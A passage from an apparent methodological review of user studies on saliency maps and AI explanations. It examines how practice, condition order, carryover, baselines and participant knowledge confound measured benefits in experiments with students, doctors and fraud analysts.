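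In the text experiments, estimates rose instead. Participants read passages from history and computer science textbooks, along with the AI's guess at the subject and the five words that contributed most to that guess. In the first experiment, 144 people saw three rounds of 15 passages in a fixed order, and their estimates rose after each round. To check whether the order was responsible, Honeycutt and colleagues repeated the experiment with 94 students and counterbalanced the rounds. Estimates again rose from the first round to the third, but the round explained only 4.5% of the variation, compared with 16.6% in the first experiment.

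Part of the original rise may therefore have come from the fixed order, though the two experiments also recruited different kinds of participants. The paper doesn't describe any counterbalancing in the face experiment, so more glaring errors in the last round could explain some of the fall there.

The students also rated the highlighted words as more relevant in the third round than in the first. The researchers suggest that people gradually adapted to the AI's way of classifying texts. The researchers had deliberately corrupted the classifier so that it treated "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as evidence for history, and participants may just have become more tolerant of such odd explanations. The study did not test whether anyone could predict the classifier's answers, so the higher ratings need not mean that participants understood it better.

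The opposite trends for faces and text are hard to explain because the tasks differed in many ways. Honeycutt and colleagues think that correcting obvious errors makes people more critical, while choosing relevant words, which is partly subjective, makes them more accepting. They also note that a box around a face is more a part of the AI's answer than an explanation of it.

### Repeated trust ratings with real heatmaps

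Few of these experiments used maps computed from a real image classifier. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. The researchers showed 418 people in the UK predictions about 15 photographs of skin lesions. Each prediction came with a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for the prediction's reliability, and a heatmap. After every case, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy.

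The study varied both the instructions and the cases. Some participants saw no example predictions beforehand, while others saw confident ones, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that small changes to a photograph, such as a rotation, could greatly alter the AI's answer. Each person then saw one of five sets of cases in random order.

People who learned about the AI's limitations trusted it more on average (about 73 out of 100) than people who had seen no examples (67). The difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for general propensity to trust and other background factors. Perhaps people saw the warning as a sign of honesty, or the extra examples made the display easier to follow.

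Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the instructions. This conclusion depends heavily on how they measured calibration, the match between trust and the AI's actual performance. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings, and the instructions explained another 5.4%. But when they analysed the distance between each person's trust and benchmarks such as the AI's accuracy, the set of cases explained 30.6% of the variation on average, compared with 3.2% for the instructions.

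The larger figure could arise even if nobody noticed how good the AI was. Suppose everyone gives every prediction a trust rating of 70. If the AI is right on 10 of the 15 cases in one set and 13 of the 15 in another, the ratings differ from its accuracy by about 3 points in the first set and 17 in the second. The set of cases then explains all the variation in this distance.

Trust did not clearly become better calibrated with experience. In one analysis, it fell slightly over the 15 cases, but the decline was no longer significant once the researchers included the instructions in the statistical model. They could not get reliable results from models of how calibration changed from case to case. On average, trust was close to the AI's accuracy on the cases people had seen, but the researchers suspect this was a coincidence.

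Participants did not find out which predictions were correct, so they had little chance to learn the AI's accuracy. They had to judge each prediction from the photograph, the scores and the heatmap. Their three ratings were also so highly correlated (.87 to .93) that they may have been giving much the same answer three times. The study therefore doesn't show that trust followed the AI's observed accuracy.

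The study also does not show that trust changed with participants' skill at reading the maps, because the researchers did not test that skill. Participants who grew more confident might have learned to read the heatmaps or merely got used to seeing them. The same problem affects ratings of individual maps, such as those in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, where participants rated the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." People can rate a map highly because it looks tidy. Asking them how well they understand the AI would not solve this. In a time-series experiment by Baer and colleagues, many participants who predicted the AI little better than chance still believed they understood it.

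## Studies with doctors and other professional users

Most participants in the studies so far were students or online workers, who often had to learn the task as well as the maps. A radiologist who has read thousands of X-rays has less to learn about the task, so a change in performance during a study is more likely to come from the AI or its maps. But professionals are hard to recruit, so researchers often have each one work through many cases, sometimes twice, which introduces order effects.

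### What a washout period does

In a medical reader study, several doctors ("readers") interpret the same scans with and without help from an AI. The researchers compare their answers with a reference diagnosis, often from a panel of experts. *AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia* used a careful schedule, although its coloured overlays showed measurements of heart tissue and were not saliency maps. Six doctors read 119 scans. Three had overlays for only the first 60 scans, and the other three had them for only the remaining 59. After at least two weeks they swapped, so every doctor read every scan both ways.

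The gap between the sessions is called a washout period, a term from drug trials, where a pause lets one drug leave the body before the next one starts. In a reader study, the pause gives doctors time to forget the cases. A doctor who saw an AI mark a tumour on Monday might find it without help on Tuesday by remembering the scan. Evans (2015) notes that it is unclear whether a gap is needed, because little is known about how well radiologists recognise individual images. Their expertise might make them more likely to remember scans, since chess masters remember realistic positions much better than novices do.

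A washout period does not remove learned skills. If a doctor has learned from heatmaps to check the edges of the lungs, they will probably still do so four weeks later without the heatmaps. The unaided score then includes part of the heatmaps' benefit, as in the income data from Bin Rawshan and colleagues.

Professionals' answers can also change with trial position even without maps. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, studied British mammogram readers, who work through images in batches. According to NIHR Evidence's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, readers recalled fewer women for further tests late in a batch but detected cancer just as often. If a study always showed maps in the second half of a batch, researchers could mistake this drop in false alarms for a benefit of the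 maps.

### Heatmaps for diabetic eye disease

A Google study by Sayres and colleagues (2019) tested heatmaps as an aid to grading diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) summarises an earlier version, in which nine ophthalmologists each graded the severity of disease in 1,804 images. For each image, a doctor saw no AI output, the AI's grades, or the grades with a heatmap. Each doctor graded an image in only one condition, so they could not remember it from another. But they could still apply what they had learned from the heatmaps to images shown without them.

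For diseased eyes, the doctors chose the correct grade out of five 47.5% of the time without help, 56.9% with the AI's grades, and 61.5% with grades and heatmaps. The AI alone was correct 57.5% of the time. Adding heatmaps to the grades therefore raised accuracy by 4.6 points, less than the margin of about 5.5 points that the researchers give for each figure. For most cases, they found grades with heatmaps no more effective than grades alone. The heatmaps helped more with poor images, with diseased eyes about which the AI was uncertain, and with advanced disease where doctors often missed a feature such as scars from laser treatment.

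Heatmaps reduced accuracy on healthy eyes, according to the trade site Ophthalmology 360's summary of the published study. A possible reason is that doctors mistook highlighted spots on healthy retinas for signs of disease. About 70% of the study's images showed no retinopathy, so a loss of 2 points on healthy eyes would cancel out a gain of 4.6 points on diseased eyes.

In the published version of the study, ten doctors read 1,796 images, according to co-author Ehsan Rahimy in Ophthalmology Times' *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019). AI help slowed grading by 10 to 30 seconds per image, according to Nale (2018), who reported on a talk by Sayres. But grading time fell over the experiment in all three conditions, which Rahimy took as a sign of a learning curve. It fell most with heatmaps, according to Ophthalmology 360.

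That larger fall in grading time could mean that the doctors learned to read the heatmaps more efficiently or learned to ignore them. They may also have had more room to speed up, because they started out slower with heatmaps than without. Grading times alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The accuracy gained from adding heatmaps to the grades should have grown over the session if doctors were getting better at using the maps, and shrunk towards zero if they were ignoring them.

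### Session order in recent reader studies

Some recent studies have a washout period but give everyone the conditions in the same order. In *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three spine surgeons judged from 50 X-rays whether teenagers with scoliosis still had much growing to do. They first read the X-rays without help, then read them again at least a week later with the AI's answers and Grad-CAM heatmaps. Their average reading times fell from 34.7–43.2 seconds per case to 25.0–31.8 seconds.

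Wang and colleagues call this a crossover design, but no surgeon started with the AI, so practice may explain some of the time saved. The doctors in the Google study became faster even without help. The surgeons also never saw the AI's answers without heatmaps, so the study can't show what the heatmaps contributed.

*Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography*, which does not mention heatmaps, used the same order with a washout period of six weeks. The longer gap makes it less likely that the four readers remembered the images, but it does not remove the effect of the fixed order. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* reversed the order. Three radiologists first read 180 chest X-rays with boxes supposedly from an AI, then read them again without the boxes at least two weeks later. Practice would make the boxes look less useful, whereas it would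 make the heatmaps in the scoliosis study look more useful. *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (2026) avoided both biases by randomly assigning readers to one of two opposite orders, with four weeks between sessions.

Other studies have no washout period because doctors see the AI's output right after giving their own answer. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), doctors first diagnosed each of 154 retinal images on their own. They then saw the five diseases and five abnormalities the AI rated most likely, along with a heatmap, and gave a final answer. Remembering the image is not a problem here, because the researchers want to know how the AI's output changes a doctor's mind. But some doctors might have changed their answers after a second look even without the AI.

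In this design, what doctors learn from working with the AI can affect their later "unaided" answers. By the hundredth image, a doctor has already seen 99 heatmaps. If that experience improves the doctor's unaided accuracy, the AI will seem to help less and less. Researchers could use the same data to study learning, because a rise in unaided accuracy would show that doctors were improving at the task, though not whether the heatmaps were responsible.

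The most detailed recent analysis of session effects tested students rather than professionals. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI and once without, 28 days apart and in random order. In the AI session, students gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer, its confidence and a Grad-CAM heatmap, and then answered again. After seeing this output, they changed 184 wrong answers to right ones and 59 right answers to wrong ones, according to the original dataset's labels. Practice between sessions can't explain these changes, because both answers come from the same trial, but the comparison doesn't separate the heatmap's effect from that of the rest of the AI's output.

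The change in students' accuracy between sessions depended on which labels were used to score their answers. By the original labels, there was no clear difference. By the labels of a new panel of three doctors, the odds of a correct answer were 24% lower in the second session (p = .008). The panel considered 23 of the X-rays indeterminate, and 21 of the remaining 27 showed osteoarthritis. If students had simply become more reluctant to report disease, their scores would have fallen on these 27 X-rays but changed little on the original set, where half the knees were diseased and the gains and losses would have roughly balanced. Baltay and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it would resemble the drop in recalls among mammogram readers.

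They found no significant carryover (p = .554), but a test for carryover in this design depends on comparing the 27 students who started without the AI with the 24 who started with it, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. The students' first answers in the AI session were as accurate as their answers in the session without AI (60.4% in both). This suggests that the different procedure in the AI session did not affect accuracy by itself, but it is little evidence about learning, because about half of the students had the AI session first and any lasting learning from it would have raised both averages.

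### Training before the first case

Training can reduce learning during a study, but it can also change what doctors expect from the AI. Before their first session, nine readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* saw five examples in which the AI had correctly marked an aneurysm. The researchers wanted to familiarise them with the markings and "cultivate trust". The readers therefore saw the AI succeed first, much like the entomologists who saw an AI's correct labels first and rated its accuracy more highly at the end.

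*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* gave its 22 readers more informative training, with a ten-minute video and 100 cases that showed both the AI's decision and the true diagnosis. Only one reader had used AI before. These cases let readers learn when the AI tends to be wrong before the researchers start measuring. Neither study used saliency maps, but similar training would suit a study of them, where doctors have to learn what a misleading map looks like.

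### Dermatologists who stopped adjusting the AI

Changes in how professionals use an AI can also be a sign of learning. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 clinicians with dermatology expertise an AI that explains its predictions through concepts. It estimates whether a photograph shows features such as a plaque or scales, then uses those estimates to predict whether the skin lesion is malignant. The clinicians could change each estimate with a slider and see whether the prediction changed. One group also had saliency maps.

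Each clinician diagnosed ten images in random order. The number of slider adjustments per image fell at first in both groups. It fell sharply in the group with saliency maps, and later recovered in the group without them. Furby and colleagues suggest that the maps gave clinicians extra insight into the AI's estimates, so they had less need to experiment.

The data are too sparse to show a difference between the groups. Only seven of the 12 clinicians used the sliders. They made 93 adjustments, but only 11 came from the group with saliency maps, on about five images. One clinician who tried the sliders on the first few images out of curiosity and then stopped could produce much of the "sharp decline". The clinicians may also have lost interest because only 14 of the 93 adjustments changed the AI's prediction. Diagnoses were more accurate with saliency maps (81.7%) than without them (75.0%),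 but this difference was not significant either (p = .09).

A second experiment gives better evidence of learning. In it, 104 people who were not professional players played blackjack with advice from a similar AI. Over 14 games, they made fewer and fewer adjustments when the AI had read the cards correctly, but continued to make about two per move when it had misread them. A general loss of interest would have reduced adjustments in both cases, so the players seem to have learned when an adjustment was worth making. The experiment does not show that saliency maps helped them learn this.

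### The fraud analysts who took part twice

Two studies of fraud detection show how hard it is to remove order effects with only three participants. Both used tabular data, and their explanations listed the six features that contributed most to a fraud score instead of showing heatmaps. Features shown in green lowered the score, and those in red raised it.

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues asked three professional analysts to accept or reject online purchases. The analysts first worked with the transaction data alone, then with the AI's fraud score as well, and finally with explanations from three methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter. The researchers chose this order so that the analysts could get used to each new kind of information in turn. But it also meant that the analysts had the most practice, and perhaps the most fatigue, when they saw explanations.

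Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues redesigned the study and ran it with the same three analysts, showing them only transactions they had not seen before (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2022). The table compares the results.

| | Data only | With score | With explanations | With placebo explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, accuracy | 62.0% | 51.0% | 56.5–59.7% | not tested |
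| First study, seconds per decision | 59.5 | 44.6 | 43.0–50.3 | not tested |
| Second study, accuracy | 76.6% | 82.2% | 80.9–83.2% | 81.2–82.7% |
| Second study, seconds per decision | 79.2 | 51.3 | 57.7–67.3 | 56.3–62.2 |

In the first study, accuracy fell when the analysts got the score and partly recovered when they got explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe that recovery as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. Even a significant recovery could have come from the analysts adjusting to the score.

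The second study changed several things at once. Fraudulent transactions made up 15% of the total, the real rate, compared with half in the first study. Analysts could now escalate a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Each condition had 500 transactions, up from 200 or 300. The researchers also added two placebo conditions, one with random features and one with irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

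They also changed the main measure from accuracy to the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. At a fraud rate of 15%, an analyst who accepted every purchase would be about 85% accurate and catch no fraud. Under the new measure, missing a $100 fraud costs $300, while rejecting an honest $100 purchase costs $80. By this measure, the analysts did no better with explanations than with the score alone, and no better with real explanations than with placebos.

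But the analysts again worked through the stages in a fixed order, and among the explanation conditions, SHAP came first and the placebos last. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that decisions took 11 seconds longer with SHAP than with random explanations, and suggest that the analysts "seemingly got better at ignoring explanations".

A simpler possible reason for those 11 seconds is that analysts escalated fewer transactions when the explanations were random. The researchers' measure of decision time adds ten minutes for every escalated transaction. Analysts escalated 3.2% of transactions with SHAP and 1.2% with random explanations, which makes the average time with SHAP 12 seconds longer. They may therefore have spent just as long on random explanations as on SHAP. One analyst did say in an interview that they stopped using explanations that made no sense and worked much faster as a result,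 but another kept checking the explanations carefully.

The analysts were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score, and 27–36% with real explanations. SHAP, the first of the three real methods they saw, produced the lowest confidence of the three. When the placebos appeared, confidence fell back to about the level of the score-only stage. The gradual drift found in other rating studies could explain the rise, but drift alone can't explain the fall. The analysts must therefore have reacted to the content of the explanations, though their decisions did not improve in line with their confidence.

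With three analysts and three explanation methods, each analyst could have started with a different method. This would not have removed every order effect, but SHAP would not always have been the newest display. The score lowered accuracy in the first study and raised it in the second, but so much else changed between the studies that this reversal cannot be attributed to any single change.

### Many cases, few people

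Studies with professionals can reveal slow learning that short experiments would miss. If the Google study divided its images evenly, each doctor saw about 600 heatmaps, many times more than participants saw in most of the other studies. Professionals also bring habits and knowledge that students don't have. With the AI's help, general ophthalmologists in the Google study matched its accuracy, and retina specialists exceeded it.

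However, these studies can leave out the feedback that professionals learn from at work. The fraud analysts said that they regularly get feedback in their jobs, including examples of transactions they misjudged. In the experiment they got none and spent little time with each kind of explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest giving analysts a training period and a performance review in each condition before measuring differences.

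Adding cases to a study can't make up for having too few participants when some people learn and others don't. If just under half of professionals learned from heatmaps, as in the best group in the time-series experiment by Baer and colleagues, about a quarter of studies with three professionals would include only learners or only non-learners. Even with thousands of readings, such a study would give a poor estimate of how much other professionals would learn, although it would measure precisely how much those three had learned.

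## What reviews of the user studies show, and which other confounds could explain mixed results

Most experiments test one task with one procedure, so no single experiment can show why results on saliency maps disagree, but reviews can compare many experiments. Müller reviewed 68 studies of how saliency maps affect people's performance with images and looked for conditions under which the maps help. Müller did not test practice as a condition, but described several others that could produce mixed results without any learning.

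### Benefits, null effects and costs

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared saliency maps with a condition without them. Müller found benefits in 55.3% of the 47, null effects in 70.2% and negative effects in 29.8%. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes. The Google study of diabetic eye disease counts in all three groups. Its heatmaps helped doctors assess diseased eyes, misled them about healthy ones and made no clear difference overall.

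Of the 47 studies, 26 found a benefit, 33 a null effect and 14 a negative effect. These add up to 73 outcomes, so between 13 and 26 of the studies must have reported more than one kind. Much of the disagreement is therefore within studies, for example between types of image or saliency methods. Müller warns against reading too much into the percentages, because a study with an overall benefit and a negative effect in one condition counts equally under both.

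Some of these outcomes are also poorly supported. Only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported statistical analyses of people's performance. In the rest, a reported benefit may be a chance difference between two averages. Müller included small studies and studies without statistical tests to cover the whole range of research.

### Could practice explain the mixed results?

In principle, learning can make saliency maps appear to help, hurt or make no difference. Practice can look like a benefit or a cost of the maps, depending on the order of conditions, and carryover or a short study can hide a real benefit.

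Müller reports that 22.1% of the studies used purely within-participant designs, where carryover between conditions is possible, and another 22.1% used purely between-participant designs, where it is not. The mixed designs (47.6%) are not necessarily a problem, because each person might see only one kind of map but several kinds of image. Only 10.3% of the studies varied the training session, and these were about teaching people to tell similar categories apart.

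Practice may have inflated the benefit in the wolf study by Ribeiro and colleagues, which used a fixed order, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for the mixed results. Colin and colleagues used the same procedure for three datasets, with separate groups for each kind of map, and found benefits for wolves and leaves but not for foxes. Müller found that when people had to understand the AI, maps usually helped more where the AI was wrong, but when people had to classify the images themselves, maps helped only where it was right. Practice alone would not be expected to produce this pattern, because someone who got better at a task would normally improve on both kinds of image.

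Müller concludes that the main influences on the results are the task, the AI's accuracy and the condition researchers compare the maps with. Practice isn't on this list, but that is only weak evidence that practice doesn't matter, because Müller took the list from differences that the studies reported, and few studies varied practice. Müller makes a similar point about saliency methods, which made a difference in 52.9% of the studies partly because 79.4% of the studies varied the method.

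Müller has published a table that describes every study on 70 variables, including the type of design, the factors that varied within participants, the procedure and the number of trials. Anyone could use it to run a partial check. If a fixed order had inflated the benefits, benefits should be more common in studies where each person worked both with and without maps. If people had needed more time to learn to read the maps, null effects should be more common in short studies. However, the table has no separate entries for the order of conditions, practice trials or feedback. With only 47 studies, which also differ in their tasks, images and AIs, neither pattern would be conclusive.

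### Small effects and small studies

Mixed results can also arise when the true effect is the same everywhere but too small for most studies to detect. The best estimate of its size comes from a meta-analysis, which statistically combines results from multiple studies. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks. The studies used text and tables as well as images, and tested several kinds of explanation besides saliency maps.

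Haag divided the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of individual scores, which gives a standardized mean difference. In a comparison with 4,589 participants, people who had an AI with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no AI. In a comparison with 7,706 participants, they did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the AI without explanations. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the explanations added about one point. For the group of explanations that includes saliency maps, the figure was 0.11 standard deviations.

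If the true benefit were 0.09 in every study and each study had 30 people per group, chance alone would spread most results between about −0.4 and 0.6. Some studies would seem to show a clear benefit and others a clear harm. A study would need roughly 1,900 people per group to reliably detect a benefit of 0.09.

Haag found that results varied more than chance would produce, though not much more in the comparison with AI without explanations. In that comparison, an estimated 50% of the variation between results was not due to sampling error. This share fell to 15% when Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, although removing extreme results makes the rest look more consistent. In the comparison with no AI, the share was 86% and stayed high.

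The order of conditions can't explain this variation, because Haag excluded studies in which the same people worked under several conditions. Haag did so because learning and carryover would distort the estimates.

Weak methods may explain some of the benefits. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or dropping participants after the fact. The benefit of adding explanations was 0.28 in high-risk studies but 0.05 in low-risk ones, where it was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall benefit fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = .06).

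The meta-analysis can't show how much people learn from explanations. Haag excluded studies that gave explanations only after a task, to help with the next one, and studies in which people predicted the AI's answers. Most experiments designed to measure learning from saliency maps fall into one of these two groups.

### Tasks that people can do by eye

A map is unlikely to help much if people can already see what it shows. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested maps on everyday objects and dog breeds. The 320 participants saw photographs with the AI's label and confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw one of three kinds of heatmap, and others saw three similar images from the AI's training data. Two of the heatmaps, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, explained the AI's label. The third, a control, marked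 the most eye-catching object independently of the AI.

Everyone answered five practice questions with feedback, then 30 scored questions mixed with ten that checked whether they were following the instructions. Each person used only one kind of explanation, so carryover between conditions can't explain the results. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| What people saw besides the label | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
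|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Score and Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Score and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Score and control heatmap | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Score and similar images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference with everyday objects. Nguyen and colleagues note that heatmaps often highlighted the main object whether the AI was right or wrong. But each group had only about 32 people, so the true effect could be about four points in either direction.

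Most participants needed help with dog breeds, but the heatmaps did not help them. The maps tended to mark a large part of the dog's body rather than the feature that distinguishes the breed. People shown Extremal Perturbation maps did significantly worse than those shown only the confidence score. A map therefore does not necessarily make a task easier, even when people can't do the task by eye.

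The researchers also tested 11 machine-learning experts. The five who used Grad-CAM already knew such methods well but averaged only 68.0%. This group is far too small for a firm conclusion, but its scores don't suggest that more experience with heatmaps would have helped the other participants.

### How the AI's accuracy can turn a benefit into a cost

The choice of images also affected the results. In the main comparison, the AI's label was wrong for two thirds of the images, because the researchers had deliberately included many errors and images altered to fool the AI. They also estimated people's accuracy on a natural mix of ordinary photographs, which the AI usually labels correctly. For everyday objects, this estimate was 84.8% with the confidence score alone and up to 88.8% with a heatmap. The same experiment can therefore suggest no benefit or a benefit of several percentage points,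 depending on the mix of images.

A greater tendency to agree with the AI could produce such a difference. Nguyen and colleagues found that people shown explanations accepted more of the AI's labels, except for those shown the control heatmap, who rejected more. Suppose maps make people accept an extra 10% of the correct labels and an extra 10% of the wrong ones. If the AI is right on 80% of the images, people's accuracy rises by 8 points on those images and falls by 2 on the others, a net gain of 6 points. If the AI is right on half of the images, accuracy doesn't change. If it is right on a third, accuracy falls by about 3 points.

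In this example, people behave the same way in all three studies and learn nothing, yet one study would show a benefit, one no effect and one a harm. The example also fits Müller's finding that maps help people classify images only when the AI is right. Researchers can check for this by reporting participants' accuracy separately for the AI's correct and wrong answers.

### Weak and strong baselines

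The apparent benefit of a map also depends on what researchers compare it with. Random guessing is the weakest baseline. Müller describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2022) in which participants saw an image and a saliency map for each of four possible categories. The categories had names like "class 1" and "class 2", so only the maps distinguished them. People did better than chance, but this is weak evidence that maps are useful when people can read the category names. Lu and colleagues (2021) compared pieces of an image chosen by a saliency method with randomly chosen pieces, which is also a weak baseline.

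Müller cites four studies that compared people's performance with random guessing. In each, participants who saw maps did no better than chance in at least one condition. Even beating chance would not show that the maps helped, because participants could have relied on what they knew beforehand or learned without the maps.

A strong baseline can make a useful explanation look unnecessary. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked participants to judge whether each of five attributes mattered to a classifier that told two kinds of invented animal apart. The animals differed mainly in the position of their legs, but the classifier also used their colour and the shape of the blocks they were made of.

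The baseline group saw 50 images in a grid, sorted by how certain the classifier was that each showed one animal or the other. A second group saw counterfactuals, which are versions of an image altered to gradually change the classifier's answer. On average, 80.8% of judgements were correct with the grid and 84.5% with counterfactuals, which was not a significant difference (p = .441). Counterfactuals added less than 4 points over the grid, but they would seem to add more than 34 if compared with guessing, which would give 50%.

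The same reasoning applies to saliency maps, although Sixt and colleagues did not test them. People can learn a good deal from images and the AI's answers, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues found with photographs and questions. If the group with maps also sees more examples than the group without them, researchers may credit the maps with what people learned from the examples. Sixt and colleagues avoided this by showing every group the same number of images.

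A third group saw concepts, presented as sets of example images with highlighted regions. Only 32.2% of this group's judgements were correct, worse than guessing. The highlights often covered the whole animal, so participants could not tell whether its colour, shape or posture mattered, a limitation that ordinary saliency maps share.

Only 59.2% of people who used the grid recognised that colour mattered, compared with 82.3% of those who used counterfactuals. Averaging over all five attributes hides this advantage of counterfactuals, partly because they also led more people to think wrongly that the background mattered.

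### Maps shown together with the AI's answer

In some studies, one group gets both the AI's answer and a map, while the other gets neither. Any difference between the groups then includes the benefit of the AI's answer, which is often much larger than the map's. Haag's two estimates, 0.52 and 0.09, suggest how large this confound can be, but they come from partly different studies, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other.

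Müller describes a study by Jungmann and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists diagnosed breast cancer. Saliency maps alone did not make them more accurate, but maps combined with the AI's predictions and confidence scores did. If the study had tested only the combination, readers might have attributed the improvement to the maps.

Müller excluded several studies by Cabitza, Natali and colleagues because they did not separate the two effects. In these studies people searched images for a target, a task in which knowing where to look should help. Müller therefore could not assess saliency maps in one of the tasks where they seem most likely to be useful.

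### Tasks that do not depend on location

In other tasks, people know where to look but not how to interpret what they see. Chu and colleagues (2020) asked people to estimate age from photographs of faces. According to Müller, neither the presence of saliency maps nor their quality affected accuracy. People can find wrinkles without a map, and the map doesn't show how many years to add for them.

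Location matters more in chess, where Puri and colleagues (2019) used saliency maps to highlight important pieces and squares. One saliency method helped experienced players choose better moves, while two others led them to choose worse ones by highlighting too much or too little. In a 2024 study by Müller and colleagues, people used simulated highlights to inspect images for faults, and they did worse with misplaced highlights than with none.

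This difference between tasks also affects how researchers should interpret a null result. More practice in reading the maps might have helped if people had trouble finding the relevant region, but it probably would not have changed the result if they could already find it, as with faces. Researchers can check which was the case by asking people without maps to point to the region they think matters.

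### What participants already know

Studies may also disagree because their participants know different amounts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) proposes that this causes many of the inconsistencies in research on explanations. It recommends that researchers test participants' knowledge rather than rely on their own ratings of it.

Nguyen and colleagues asked participants before each question whether they knew the category. They estimate that this knowledge increased accuracy by 1 to 6 percentage points, about as much as most of the differences between their heatmap groups and the group with only the confidence score. Random assignment should balance such knowledge between groups in one study, but not between separate studies. Sixt and colleagues reduced the problem by inventing animals and teaching all participants about them in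 tutorial videos.

There is little direct evidence on how users' knowledge changes the effect of saliency maps. Müller found only one study that tested whether users' expertise in the subject of the images matters. In it, Famiglini and colleagues (2024) found that more expert radiologists benefited from finely detailed maps. Less expert radiologists did better with ordinary heatmaps than with maps whose colours indicated whether a fracture was present or absent.

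### What reviews can recover about learning

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, recorded whether participants had a chance to learn in 74 studies of people working with AI, on tasks that ranged from classifying images to writing code. The typical study had one session, 30 trials (the median), no practice trials and no feedback on whether answers were right. Ten studies gave such feedback in at least one condition, and only three of those ten reported how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial.

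Berger and colleagues then compared how well people and AI did together with how well the better of the two did alone. In studies with explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. In studies with both, it did better by 0.30, though the true difference could be slightly negative. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The researchers conclude that explanations help only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is.

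That conclusion is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. None of the 74 studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the studies with feedback may have had easier tasks or more useful explanations. The researchers found the same pattern when they controlled for other features of the studies, but they could only include features that someone had recorded. Only two of the ten feedback studies combined images with explanations, so the result is weak evidence about saliency maps in particular.

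The comparison also does not measure what explanations add, because even without explanations, a human and an AI together can outperform either one alone. To find out whether feedback makes maps more useful, researchers would have to compare people who see maps with people who don't, both when they get feedback and when they don't.

Berger and colleagues point out that averages over a whole session can hide learning. If people gain nothing for ten trials and 10 points on each trial after that, as in the earlier example, their average gain over 30 trials is 6.7 points. Reviewers who have only this average can't distinguish them from people who gained 6.7 points on every trial from the start. In a longer study, only the first group's average gain would rise.

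Berger and colleagues could analyse data from individual trials for three studies. Participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals about its performance, but not otherwise. The researchers found that data from individual participants are rarely shared, and they call for more sharing. Without such data, reviewers can report how long a study lasted and whether people got feedback, but they can't tell whether participants in a study with a null result never learned to use the maps or learned too late to change the average.

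## Study designs and analyses that account for learning

Practice, carryover and differences between people and images can all change a score in a study of saliency maps. A simple model helps to show which of them a design can separate from the effect of the maps. It treats one person's score on one image as a sum:

score = baseline + map effect + practice + carryover + person + image + chance

- The baseline is the average score of people who have just started and see no maps.
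- The map effect is what a map adds while it is on the screen.
- Practice is what people have gained from earlier trials by this trial position, with or without maps. It includes task learning and familiarity with the AI, minus any loss from tiredness.
- Carryover is what earlier maps add to the current score. It is zero for anyone who has not yet seen a map, and negative if earlier maps misled people.
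- The person term is how far this participant usually scores above or below the average.
- The image term is how much easier or harder this image is than the average one.
- Chance covers everything else, such as lucky guesses.

### Counterbalancing and carryover

In the earlier example, participants named birds in two blocks. They started at 60%, practice added 8 points in the second block, and maps added 4. The table gives the expected scores for both orders, and for a case in which people who start with maps keep 3 points of the benefit once the maps are removed.

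| Order | First block | Second block | With maps minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maps, then maps | 60 | 72 | +12 |
| Maps, then no maps | 64 | 68 | −4 |
| Maps, then no maps, with carryover | 64 | 71 | −7 |

Without carryover, the differences for the two orders are +12 and −4, and their mean is the true map effect of 4. Practice cancels out because it raises the score with maps in one order and the score without maps in the other. The practice effect is half the gap between the two differences, or 8. The two orders must be weighted equally. If 30 people start without maps and 10 start with them, the average of all 40 differences is 8 points, twice the true effect.

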